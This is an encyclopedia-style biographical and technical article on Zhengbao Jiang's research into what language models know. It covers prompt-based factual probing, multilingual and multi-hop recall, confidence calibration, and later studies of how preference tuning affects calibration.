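# Zhengbao Jiang: career and research on what language models know

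## Jiang's career and the background to the research

Zhengbao Jiang is a researcher in natural language processing, the branch of computer science concerned with programs that read and write human language. Jiang completed a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2024 under Graham Neubig. Jiang's papers, most of which appeared between 2020 and 2024, deal mainly with language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, and the facts they can and cannot supply. The papers bear on whether a wrong answer shows that a model lacks the fact, whether its confidence is reliable, and whether developers should train new facts into a model or have it look them up. Researchers continued to dispute these questions after newer models replaced those of that period.

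### Education and doctorate

The earliest papers under Jiang's name are about web search. Webis' *Zhengbao Jiang*, an author page in a bibliography of information-retrieval research, lists two. A 2017 paper, with Jiang as first author, is about diversifying search results so that they cover more than one meaning of a query such as "jaguar". A 2018 paper, led by Songwei Ge, is about personalised search, which uses a person's earlier queries to rank new results. Zhicheng Dou and Ji-Rong Wen, professors at Renmin University of China in Beijing, co-wrote both. Jiang therefore probably studied at Renmin before Carnegie Mellon, but co-authorship does not prove this, and Jiang's earlier education remains unconfirmed.

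By 2019 Jiang was publishing with Neubig, whose group at the university's Language Technologies Institute, NeuLab, works on question answering, code generation, multilingual processing and the evaluation of language models. An early paper they wrote with Pengcheng Yin was *Improving Open Information Extraction via Iterative Rank-Aware Learning* (2019). Open information extraction turns sentences into short statements of the form subject, relation, object, and the extraction program attaches a probability to each statement. Jiang, Yin and Neubig found that these probabilities were a poor guide for comparing statements from different sentences, so they added a training signal that marked each extracted statement as right or wrong. Jiang later studied a similar question in language models, namely how far their own probabilities can be trusted.

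Carnegie Mellon University lists Jiang among its doctoral graduates of August 6, 2024, with Neubig as advisor. Jiang's thesis is titled *Towards More Factual Large Language Models: Parametric and Non-Parametric Approaches*. The doctorate's start date is unconfirmed.

Jiang's present role is unclear. *Zhengbao Jiang*, a profile on the conference-talk site Underline, still lists Jiang as a doctoral student focusing on question answering and reasoning using retrieval and prompting. Jiang takes no position there on AI safety, risk or governance, and the technical papers are not evidence of one.

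### Facts inside a model and facts outside it

The thesis title refers to both parametric approaches, which work on the knowledge inside a language model, and non-parametric approaches, which supply knowledge from outside it. This division is still in use. *External Knowledge Integration in Large Language Models* (Yadav, 2026) surveys both kinds of methods for making models more accurate.

A language model is a program trained on text to predict the next or missing words. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To continue a text, the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A simple routine then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Some models, including several that Jiang studied around 2020, fill gaps inside a sentence instead of continuing it. A prompt is the text a person gives a model to get an answer.

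For an answer of several tokens, the probabilities multiply. If *q* is the question and the answer *a* consists of the tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, then

P(*a* | *q*) = P(*a*₁ | *q*) × P(*a*₂ | *q*, *a*₁) × … × P(*a*ₙ | *q*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ₋₁).

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of India and gives "New" a probability of 0.90, then "Delhi" 0.95. The probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.855. This number measures how likely the model is to produce those words, which may differ from the chance that the answer is true. For example, "Delhi" alone is a different string with its own share of the probability, although many people would accept it as the same answer.

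The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers set during training. *GPTScore* (2024), by Jinlan Fu, Jiang and colleagues, compared models with between 80 million and 175 billion parameters. During training, the model predicts a token in a real text, and the training procedure then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the true token more probable. This lowers −log P(true token | context), which is close to zero when the model gives the true token a probability near 1 and grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero.

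A language model's parameters come to store facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. If many training texts mention that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, "Warsaw" becomes a probable continuation of a prompt about her birthplace. The parameters that produce this answer also help produce answers about other things, and the model has no entry for Curie like the one in an encyclopedia. Researchers therefore usually have to prompt a model to find out which facts it holds, and the result can depend on how they word the question.

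This way of storing facts has known weaknesses. *Knowledge Augmented Methods for Natural Language Processing and Beyond* points out that models have trouble with facts that are rare in their training text, that their knowledge goes out of date, and that a limited number of parameters cannot hold everything. Models also tend to hallucinate, producing fluent but false statements.

In closed-book question answering, a model answers from its parameters alone, while in open-book question answering it also receives documents. Retrieval augmentation supplies these documents automatically. A search program called the retriever finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt with the question, so the model computes P(*a* | *q*, *d*), the probability of answer *a* given question *q* and documents *d*. BM25, a long-established retrieval formula, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question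 and gives rare words more weight. Dense retrieval converts both texts into vectors, or lists of numbers, and ranks passages by how closely their vectors match the question's, so it can connect "film" with "movie", which BM25 cannot.

Retrieval makes corrections easy, because an editor can change a document without retraining the model. But the retriever may miss the right passage, and even with that passage in the prompt, the model's answer may contradict it.

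### Work with researchers at companies

Much of Jiang's doctoral research involved people at technology companies, and some of it dealt with knowledge in forms other than running text. *CoRI* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2021) is about knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between named things. Jiang worked on the paper at Amazon, according to a footnote that does not describe the work as an internship. The research was evidently useful to its senior author, Xin Luna Dong, who was at Amazon from 2016 to 2021. Dong founded the company's graph of products and started the large-scale extraction of web knowledge for the graph behind its voice assistant, Alexa.

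*CoRI* addresses the mismatch between statements extracted from the web, which use whatever words their writers chose, and knowledge graphs, which have a fixed list of relations. A web page may call someone a "parent" where the graph distinguishes father from mother. Earlier methods translated each statement separately, using the names and relations around it. With little context, they could give one child two fathers.

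Jiang and colleagues added a second step. A first model predicts a relation for every pair of names, and a second model can then revise each prediction using the same information and the predictions for neighbouring pairs. In the paper's example, web text describes both Burton and Marie as a "parent" of Nell, and the first model predicts "father" for both. The prediction for Burton is well supported because another statement describes him as the father of Billy. The second model receives that prediction as input and has been trained on families in the graph, so it can change Marie's relation to "mother".

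In use, the proposals for neighbouring pairs are sometimes wrong, and the training had to reproduce this. The researchers therefore split the training data into parts and generated the proposals for each part with a model trained on the others. They also used graph entries that had no counterpart in the web text, by inventing a counterpart for each. They chose the invented wordings according to observed frequencies. For example, if 30% of the known father–child pairs appeared with the word "parent", an invented father–child statement would get that word with a probability of 30%.

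The full method raised the area under the curve (AUC) from .677 to .748 on one of two datasets. AUC is a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when a system ranks its correct predictions above its wrong ones. The test was fairly demanding because the models trained on 20% of the matched pairs and were tested on the other 80%. The gain shows that checking predictions against one another is useful. The facts here sit in an explicit graph, so the result does not bear directly on what a language model knows.

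For the next company project, *OmniTab*, Jiang, Mao and colleagues (2022) built a model that answers questions about tables. This paper does describe an internship, at Microsoft Azure AI, and Weizhu Chen of Microsoft was the senior author. One of its examples is a table of films that topped the American box office in 2002, with the question of which film came just before *Collateral Damage*. To answer, a model has to match the words of the question to the right columns and cells, then compare dates. People can write such questions and answers for training, but the work is slow, so the researchers wanted to use very few.

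They prepared the model on two kinds of text that needed little human labour:

- **Natural sentences.** A retriever paired about half a million Wikipedia tables with sentences from the same pages. The researchers hid the phrases that matched table cells, such as a film's title and its takings, and trained the model to restore them with the table as a guide.
- **Synthetic questions.** The researchers took half a million queries in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and had a second model rewrite them as English questions. Running a query on its table gave the correct answer automatically.

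The rewriting model made mistakes, so the researchers filtered its output. They generated 50 candidate wordings for each additional query and kept those most likely to lead a table-reading model to the known answer. They then retrained the rewriting model on the best of these. Choosing wordings by the rewriting model's own probabilities did not consistently help.

After final training on 128 human-written questions, OmniTab correctly answered 41.4% of the test questions in WikiTableQuestions, a standard benchmark, compared with 25.2% for the best competing system. It scored 38.4% when the earlier training used only natural sentences and 37.5% when it used only synthetic questions. The questions that only the model trained on natural sentences got right shared more words with the table, while those that only the model trained on synthetic questions got right more often required counting or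 nesting one query inside another.

With the complete training set of about 11,000 questions, the lead over the best competitor shrank to 2.7 points, so the method was mostly a substitute for human annotation. The figure of 128 leaves out some of the human work behind the result, because the SQL queries followed templates from a larger collection that people had annotated. But the competing system had trained on the same kind of queries, so that extra work does not explain OmniTab's lead.

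OmniTab writes a table out row by row as ordinary text and gives it to a general-purpose model, with no components designed specifically for tables. Zhiruo Wang, Jiang and colleagues took a similar view of table search in *Table Retrieval May Not Necessitate Table-specific Model Design* (2022). They found that a table's layout hardly mattered for finding the right table in more than 70% of the cases they examined. A text retriever trained on tables written out as text did at least as well as a specialised one.

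With Jane Dwivedi-Yu, Timo Schick and other researchers at Meta, Jiang helped build *EditEval* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions to revise text. The tasks include making a passage more cohesive, paraphrasing it, removing bias and updating outdated information. OpenAI's InstructGPT and Meta's PEER, both from 2022, did best on average. Most of the models did worse than systems trained for the individual tasks, especially at removing bias and updating information. The researchers also found that common automatic measures of editing quality often disagreed, and that the best prompt for one model did not necessarily work well for another.

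Dwivedi-Yu also co-wrote *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2023), in which a model searches for documents repeatedly while it writes. Other Meta researchers worked with Jiang on a 2024 paper about training models on questions before training them on new documents.

The longest of these partnerships was with Bosch Research, the research arm of the German engineering company. Jun Araki co-wrote six papers with Jiang and Neubig between 2020 and 2022, and Haibo Ding joined them on four. Shared authorship does not show that Jiang held a post at Bosch. *Generalizing Natural Language Analysis through Span-relation Representations* (2020), written with Wei Xu and Araki, treated ten language tasks, from grammar to the detection of opinions, as a single task of labelling stretches of text and the relations between them. One general model then performed about as well as the specialised ones.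 The other five papers are about question answering and the facts in language models. They include a 2020 study of how much the wording of a prompt changes the answer and a 2021 study of whether a model's probabilities match its accuracy.

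## Whether a wrong answer means the model lacks the fact

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, gives Intel as its first choice to fill the gap in "DirectX is developed by _", although DirectX is a Microsoft product. This wrong answer alone doesn't show whether BERT's parameters lack the fact or the prompt failed to draw it out. The second explanation fits this case better, because BERT puts Microsoft first when the prompt is "_ released the DirectX".

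### Hand-written prompts and the lower bound

The DirectX fact has the same form as those in LAMA, a test that Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). The researchers wrote one template by hand for each relation, filled in the subject and left the object blank, as in "Dante was born in _". A model passes if it gives the right word the highest probability. The largest part of the test covers 41 relations from Wikidata, a public database, with up to 1,000 facts for each. All the answers are single tokens, because longer ones would have required extra choices about how a model generates text.

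BERT-base (110 million parameters) got 31.1% of these facts right, and BERT-large (340 million) got 32.3%. The other models scored below 20%. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0%, so BERT's lead over that baseline was modest. But the right word was among BERT's top ten choices about 60% of the time.

Petroni and colleagues noticed that other templates sometimes worked better, and argued that LAMA measures a lower bound on what a model knows. This assumes that a model answers correctly only when it knows the fact, though it can also guess correctly. Under that assumption, a prompt draws out only facts the model knows, and a different prompt may draw out more. Trying more prompts can raise the bound, but no number of failures proves that a fact is absent.

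### Searching for better prompts

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried to raise the lower bound on what a model knows in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, which appeared in a journal in 2020. In their example, "Obama is a _ by profession" and "Obama worked as a _" test the same fact, but the second may work better if the model's training text used similar wording. People cannot easily predict which wording will work for a model, so the researchers generated candidate prompts automatically.

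Their first method mined prompts from Wikipedia. A program collected sentences that contained both the subject and the object of a known fact, and kept the words between them. "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" became "x was born in y". Keeping only the words between the names does not work for "The capital of France is Paris", where the key word comes before both. For such sentences, the program traced the grammatical links between the names and kept all the text those links spanned, giving "capital of x is y".

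In the second method, the researchers paraphrased a prompt by translating it into German and back. They generated seven candidates at each step and kept the versions with the highest probability under the translation models. This could turn "x shares a border with y" into "x adjoins y".

They then measured how well each prompt worked on a separate set of facts, none of which appeared in the test. The simplest option was to use the most accurate prompt for each relation. They also combined prompts *t*₁ to *t*ₙ by giving each possible answer *y* for a subject *x* the score

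*w*₁ log P(*y* | *x*, *t*₁) + … + *w*ₙ log P(*y* | *x*, *t*ₙ).

The weights *w* add up to 1, and the researchers tuned them on the separate facts to make the right answers as probable as possible. Because of the logarithm, an answer loses heavily if any prompt with a large weight makes it very improbable. The best results for each approach were as follows:

| Prompts for each relation | BERT-base | BERT-large |
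|---|---|---|
| One hand-written prompt | 31.1% | 32.3% |
| Best single prompt | 34.1% | 39.4% |
| Weighted combination | 39.6% | 43.9% |
| Any prompt succeeds | 52.6% | 56.1% |

Small changes in wording sometimes had large effects. Replacing "x plays in y position" with "x plays at y position" raised accuracy on that relation by 23.2 points. For religion, "x who converted to y" scored 60 points higher than the hand-written "x is affiliated with the y religion". The last row of the table counts a fact as known if any of the prompts produces it. That method requires already having the answers, and trying dozens of prompts makes lucky guesses more likely.

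Poor prompts can also hide differences between models. ERNIE, a model with added information about named entities, outscored BERT-base by 1 point with hand-written prompts and by 4.2 points with the weighted combination of prompts.

### Whether the prompts supply the answers

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, objected to using known facts to search for prompts. Keeping the training facts separate from the test facts prevents simple copying, but the two sets can share patterns. For example, French is the right answer for more than half of the people in LAMA's native-language questions, so a prompt that makes "French" more probable will score well whether or not the model knows anything about them.

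There is strong evidence that a prompt search can absorb patterns from its training facts. A simple classifier trained on such facts, without a language model, correctly predicted 24.6% of the answers in LAMA. It used the frequency of answers and clues in names, such as the maker's name in "Chevrolet Impala". Zhong and colleagues also ran their prompt search, OptiPrompt, on a network built like BERT but with random parameters, which held no facts. The search still found prompts that produced some correct answers. OptiPrompt adjusts lists of numbers instead of choosing words, so it can absorb patterns more freely than the earlier method. But the mined and paraphrased prompts showed signs of the same problem. One of the highest-ranked prompts for occupation was "_ and actors x".

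To see how much this mattered, the researchers separated the facts that their control models could predict from the rest. The best single prompts of Jiang and colleagues raised BERT-base's accuracy from 41.5% to 47.0% on the predictable facts, but only from 24.3% to 25.6% on the harder ones, so most of that gain is suspect. OptiPrompt reached 33.0% on the harder facts, which is the strongest evidence against the objection. Because the control models had failed on all of these facts, BERT probably did hold some that the hand-written prompts had missed. This is not conclusive, since there may be a pattern that the controls did not find.

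This comparison did not include the weighted combinations, which produced the largest gains. For those, Jiang and colleagues reported a second measure that gives each distinct answer equal weight, however often it occurs. Always guessing the most common answer scores 2.2% on this measure. The weighted combination raised BERT-base from 22.8% to 26.6%, a gain of 3.8 points, compared with 8.5 points on the ordinary measure. Better prompts did recover more facts, but fewer than the headline figures suggest.

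### Other languages and longer answers

A model may also give a fact in one language and miss it in another. In *X-FACTR*, Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) extended the LAMA approach to 23 languages, including English, Chinese, Marathi and Yoruba. They adapted the prompts to each language's grammar so that a Russian verb, for example, agrees with the gender of its subject.

X-FACTR also allows answers of several tokens, which more than three quarters of the facts in its database require. Models like BERT fill a fixed number of gaps, so the researchers tried each prompt with one gap, then two, and so on up to five or ten, and kept the answer with the highest total log probability. They also compared ways of filling the gaps. The simplest fills them all at once, while another fills the gap with the most confident prediction first and later revises the least confident choices.

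The method used to fill in the blank could determine whether a model gave the right answer. Asked for the capital of India, the multilingual version of BERT gave "Rajasthan" with the simple method and "New Delhi" with the best one. On English answers of several tokens, the more elaborate method raised accuracy from 5.6% to 11.1%. But accuracy on single-token answers fell from 22.4% to 9.3%, partly because longer phrases replaced correct short ones. For "Enrique Iglesias used to communicate in _", the simple method gave "Spanish" and the more elaborate one gave "his own words".

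The multilingual models scored below 15% overall even in well-resourced languages such as English and Spanish, and below 5% in some poorly resourced ones, including Marathi and Yoruba. Multilingual BERT answered correctly in only one language for about half of the facts it got right at all. In English it completed "Tencent QQ is developed by _" with "QQ", but in Chinese it correctly named Tencent. The model uses the same parameters for both languages, so the English error did not mean that it lacked the fact.

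Jiang and colleagues then tried to link the languages by training the model further on Wikipedia sentences with some names switched into another language, such as a Greek "Obama" in an English sentence. This raised accuracy on Greek prompts from 4.5% to 9.3%, but training on unmixed sentences raised it to 11.5%. Mixing did better only when English answers to Greek prompts also counted as correct, with 18.4% against 12.7%. It helped the model retrieve facts from a Greek prompt, though often in English. Some of the improvement over the original model may come from newly learned facts, because the training sentences mentioned people and things from the test.

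### Facts that a model holds but does not use

A model can also answer two simple questions correctly but fail on a question that combines them. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering*. In one example, a model correctly answered that Corona beer comes from Mexico and that Felipe Calderón was Mexico's president in 2011. When asked who was president in 2011 of the country where Corona is made, it answered Juan Manuel Santos, who was president of Colombia.

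The study compared UnifiedQA, which answered from its parameters, with RAG, which received passages containing the answers. When the models answered both component questions correctly, UnifiedQA still got 15% of the compound questions wrong, and RAG got 12% wrong. When they got only the second component right, UnifiedQA still answered the compound question correctly 46% of the time and RAG 75%, so a correct compound answer is poor evidence that a model holds both facts.

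UnifiedQA scored 33.3% on compound questions after training on both simple and compound questions, but 17.0% after training on simple questions alone. Adding pairs of simple questions joined end to end to the simple-question training raised the score to 25.7%. The joined questions contained no new facts, so the model had been failing to combine what it had learned.

In all these experiments, researchers had to infer what information a model contained. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), a group that included Jiang, avoided this difficulty in *Beyond Memorization* by training GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, to memorise passages, each with its own title or number. Given the number, the model could recite 95% of the test passages exactly. But when they asked for one particular sentence, it succeeded only 34.5% of the time, mostly when the sentence came first in the passage.

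The model did much better when it recited the whole passage before giving the sentence, getting 98.5% correct. Reciting puts the passage into the text the model is working from, where it can find any part directly. It also raised accuracy on questions about the passages from 26.7% to 59.7%. Training on the passages with their sentences in varying order solved the sentence task too, while repeating the passages unchanged made results worse. This is the clearest case of a model answering wrongly about something it had stored. The researchers saw the same difficulty in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but facts that appear in many different training texts may be easier to retrieve than a passage memorised word for word.

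### Evidence from newer models

Wording still affects results. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports that some kinds of rewording brought significant gains in tests of hundreds of thousands of prompt variations on 120 tasks. Instruction tuning, a later stage of training on instructions paired with good responses, can also make a model worse at recalling facts, according to *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024).

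Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts in a model's internal computations. They collected right and wrong answers to about 1,700 questions and measured how often a scoring method placed a right answer above a wrong one. One type of score used the probabilities that the model assigns to words, and another came from a small classifier that took the model's intermediate calculations as input. Across three open models, the classifier detected 40% more knowledge on average, from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. However, the classifier was trained on about 2,000 other questions, so some of the apparent knowledge may be patterns it learned from them, which is also the objection to optimised prompts.

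In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia without such a classifier. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the original text leading up to it. To count the fact as known, they also required the model to answer four separate questions correctly, two of which ran in the opposite direction. For instance, a model had to say where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

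By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without intermediate reasoning. The gap is partly a result of the definitions, because a fact counted as stored after one success but as known only if the model succeeded on all four questions. Models probably lack more of the facts that appear only outside Wikipedia, which is a favoured source of training text. The strongest models stored nearly as many rare facts as popular ones, but their recall of the rare ones was often more than 25 points lower, which the definitions do not explain. When the models could reason before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly.

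## Whether a model's confidence can be trusted

Even the strongest models fail to recall some facts they store, and their confidence may help identify the resulting wrong answers. Researchers can calculate confidence from the probability that a model assigns to the words of its answer, or prompt the model for an estimate. If the figure is reliable, people can check answers with low confidence, and a program can search for documents in those cases.

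### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, for example, 70% are right. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, with more weight for larger groups. For *N* answers in *M* groups, where group *m* contains *n*ₘ answers,

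ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|, summed over *m* = 1 to *M*.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at three levels of confidence:

| Number of answers | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.18, and most of it comes from the answers with the highest confidence, 40% of which are wrong.

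Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random confidence gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. The model in the example scores about 0.61. Changing its three confidence levels to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 would reduce the ECE to zero but leave the AUROC unchanged, because the answers would stay in the same order.

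A low ECE can therefore be of little use. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can push its ECE towards zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. In the example, every answer would get a confidence of 0.51, which would not help anyone decide which answers to check.

### Testing T5, BART and GPT-2

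Jiang, Araki and colleagues measured the calibration of question-answering models in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), which appeared in a journal in 2021. They ran their main experiments on a 3-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 and on UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained further on many sets of questions and answers. They also tested two smaller models, BART and GPT-2, before and after similar training.

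Because the probability of a whole answer depends on its length and wording, the researchers compared each answer only with a fixed list of candidates *a*₁ to *a*ₖ:

confidence in *a* = P(*a* | *q*) / [P(*a*₁ | *q*) + … + P(*a*ₖ | *q*)].

If four candidates have probabilities of 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005, the confidence in the first is 0.5. For multiple-choice questions, the candidates were the options listed in the question given to the model. For questions whose answer was a phrase in a supplied passage, a program selected five phrases to which the model assigned high probabilities. The researchers left out questions with free-form answers because they had no good way to grade the many forms a correct answer can take.

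Jiang and his colleagues asked whether the models' probabilities were well calibrated and answered with "a relatively emphatic no". On a mixture of multiple-choice tests, UnifiedQA got 76.9% of the questions right, with an expected calibration error of 0.095. On MMLU, a harder test covering many academic and professional subjects, it got 43.7% right, with an error of 0.222. Most of its confidence values were close to 0 or 1, even when it was wrong. On a question about which process produces oxygen and sugar, it gave "respiration" a confidence of 1.00 and the right answer, "photosynthesis", 0.00.

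The answer "no" is more convincing for MMLU than for the easier questions, where the error was moderate. But the measure was fairly lenient because it counted every candidate, including the many wrong options to which the model rightly gave almost no probability.

### Attempts to repair the confidence scores

The researchers first tried changing the model's training. Ordinary training raises the probability of the right answer without comparing it with the other candidates. One alternative, the softmax method, minimises −log(confidence in the right answer), using the confidence formula above. Another, the margin method, adds a penalty for each wrong candidate of

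max(0, *m* + log P(wrong) − log P(right)).

The penalty disappears once the right answer's log probability is ahead by the chosen margin *m*.

They also adjusted the probabilities after training. Temperature scaling raises each candidate's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. With *T* = 2, confidences of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. The same candidate still has the highest probability, so accuracy does not change. A second method used decision trees, whose inputs also included how widely the model spread its probability, how unusual the question's text was and how long the texts were.

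The last two methods changed what the model scored or read. In one example, the right answer "devoted" had a probability of 0.04, while its paraphrase "dedicated" had 0.94. So the researchers used machine translation to generate paraphrases of each candidate and added up their probabilities. In the other method, they gave the model the opening sentences of a relevant Wikipedia article.

Each cell in this table gives accuracy, then ECE:

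| Version of UnifiedQA | Mixed multiple choice | MMLU | Phrase from a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.9%, 0.095 | 43.7%, 0.222 | 40.1%, 0.114 |
| Softmax training | 76.7%, 0.065 | 43.3%, 0.161 | 39.4%, 0.110 |
| Margin training | 76.9%, 0.057 | 43.1%, 0.144 | 39.1%, 0.112 |
| With temperature scaling | 76.9%, 0.049 | 43.1%, 0.075 | 40.1%, 0.107 |
| With decision trees | 77.1%, 0.055 | 43.1%, 0.088 | 40.2%, 0.103 |
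| With paraphrased answers | 76.7%, 0.051 | 42.9%, 0.122 | 39.3%, 0.114 |
| With Wikipedia evidence | 74.4%, 0.051 | 43.2%, 0.130 | 40.8%, 0.110 |
| With temperature, paraphrases and evidence | 74.8%, 0.044 | 43.1%, 0.079 | 39.8%, 0.104 |

The last five rows build on the margin-trained model for multiple choice and on the original model for phrases. On MMLU, temperature scaling nearly halved the remaining calibration error by adjusting a single number. The model still got more than half of those questions wrong, but its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. The combined method more than halved the original calibration error on the mixed questions, although accuracy fell by about 2 points, apparently because of the added evidence.

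Jiang and colleagues noted that their correction overshot on the mixed test questions, making some confidence values too low, because the best temperature was 1.35 for the training questions but would have been 1.13 for the test questions. The gains were small when the answer was a phrase from a passage, perhaps because candidates picked by a program are harder to calibrate than options written by people. The researchers measured only averages over whole datasets, so they did not establish whether calibration differs between kinds of questions within a dataset. They also did not establish how confidence scores affect the people who see them.

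Before any correction, the 11-billion-parameter UnifiedQA had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.067 on the mixed questions and 0.175 on MMLU. Both were lower than the smaller version's, which suggested that using a larger model might help.

### Why a later study reached a better result

Two years later, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters and reported much better calibration. The largest model was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, including MMLU, where UnifiedQA had done badly.

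Model size probably explains part of the difference, since calibration improved with size in both studies. The question format also mattered. Both groups gave the model lettered options, but UnifiedQA's confidence came from the probability of the option's full text, while Kadavath and colleagues used the probability of its letter. A letter is a single token, and its probability isn't split among synonyms. The Anthropic models were less well calibrated when they had to write out the option instead, or when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. Their calibration improved when the prompt included five solved examples.

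The models were also trained differently. The Anthropic models had mostly learned only to predict text, which rewards accurate probabilities for the next token, while UnifiedQA had further training on questions. That extra training can't be the whole explanation, because the original T5 was even more poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.231 on the mixed questions. A more lenient measure doesn't explain the better result either. Kadavath and colleagues counted only the model's top answer when they calculated ECE, which they say gives a higher error than counting all the options. Neither study varied these factors one at a time between the two sets of models, so their relative importance is unknown.

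Kadavath and colleagues also studied measures of confidence that do not need a list of options. In one, P(True), the model proposes an answer and then judges whether it is true or false. The probability it gives to "True" is its confidence. Without solved examples in the prompt, this probability tended to stay near 50% and was poorly calibrated. With 20 examples it was reasonably calibrated, and on short-answer tasks it improved further when the prompt also included several of the model's own attempts.

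The researchers trained an extra output to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly, using labels based on 30 attempts at each question. They called this prediction P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". It responded sensibly to evidence. For a question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included an article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

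After training on trivia, the P(IK) output had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on a passage-completion task. Training on several tasks, including passage completion, raised the latter score to 0.853. Like the temperature settings in the earlier study, training on one kind of question did not transfer reliably to another.

P(IK) may also mostly measure how hard a question is for any model. To check this, the researchers compared two models trained on different texts. Each model gave higher scores to questions that only it could answer than to questions that only the other could answer, but the difference was small, at about 6 percentage points.

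### How later training changes token probabilities

Most people use models that developers have tuned first to follow instructions and then to give the responses people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues found that a preference-tuned model looked badly calibrated, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. They warned that more intensive training might worsen calibration in ways that temperature scaling could not correct.

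Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured this effect in five pairs of open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, each pairing a model trained only to predict text with its tuned version. They asked the models 22,267 factual questions and measured confidence in each answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. ECE was between 0.017 and 0.097 for the original models and between 0.262 and 0.400 for the tuned ones. The tuned models were also 8 to 11 points less accurate, which accounts for some, but not most, of the increase in ECE.

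The tuned models' most confident answers were also less reliable. When the original Qwen3-8B gave an answer a confidence of at least 0.95, it was right 97% of the time. The tuned version gave such high confidence far more often, and those answers were right only 74% of the time.

Part of the change comes from the chat format that people use with tuned models. In one test on the same questions, the number of wrong answers with at least 0.95 confidence rose from 63 for the original Mistral-7B to 1,630 for the tuned model in chat format. For a version of Llama 3, it rose from 18 to 637. When the tuned models received the plain prompts used for the originals, they gave 864 and 108 such answers, respectively. The changed parameters therefore explain about half of the increase for Mistral but less than a fifth for Llama, although Huang and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the parameters.

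The researchers trace the problem partly to direct preference optimisation, a common preference-tuning method. It trains a model on pairs of responses and widens the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected ones. Its penalty never reaches zero, unlike that of the margin method Jiang and colleagues used, so training keeps widening the gap even when the model has no knowledge to support the choice. In a deliberately long run of ten passes through the training data, Mistral's ECE rose from 0.282 after the first pass to 0.410 after the last. With a limit on the gap, ECE still reached 0.363, but accuracy stayed at 47.6% instead of falling to 42.9%.

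Tuning can also make a model's confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and changing the temperature is unlikely to fix this. One method of detecting errors samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning. Its AUROC was 0.78 for the original models but 0.51, little better than chance, for the tuned ones, because they often repeated the same wrong answer.

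The token probability of an answer depends on the text before it, even when the answer stays the same. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five tuned open models on four sets of questions. Average confidence in the same answers was 0.149 when they followed the bare question and 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had produced them, and AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76. Whether token probabilities perform better or worse than another measure can therefore depend on what text comes before the answer when researchers measure them.

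### Confidence stated in words

Users normally see only the text a model writes, and many companies do not give researchers access to token probabilities. Both can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number, such as "80% sure". *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that a model's internal state just after its answer helps predict this number even after controlling for token probabilities, so the number is more than a copy of them.

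Preference tuning affects a model's stated confidence and its token probabilities differently. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that the stated confidence of preference-tuned models can be better calibrated than their token probabilities, though still too high. The paper itself is about small tuned models, which state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. In Kim and Kang's tests, stated confidence had an average expected calibration error of 0.43, against 0.31 for token probabilities, so asking a model to state its confidence does not reliably fix poor calibration.

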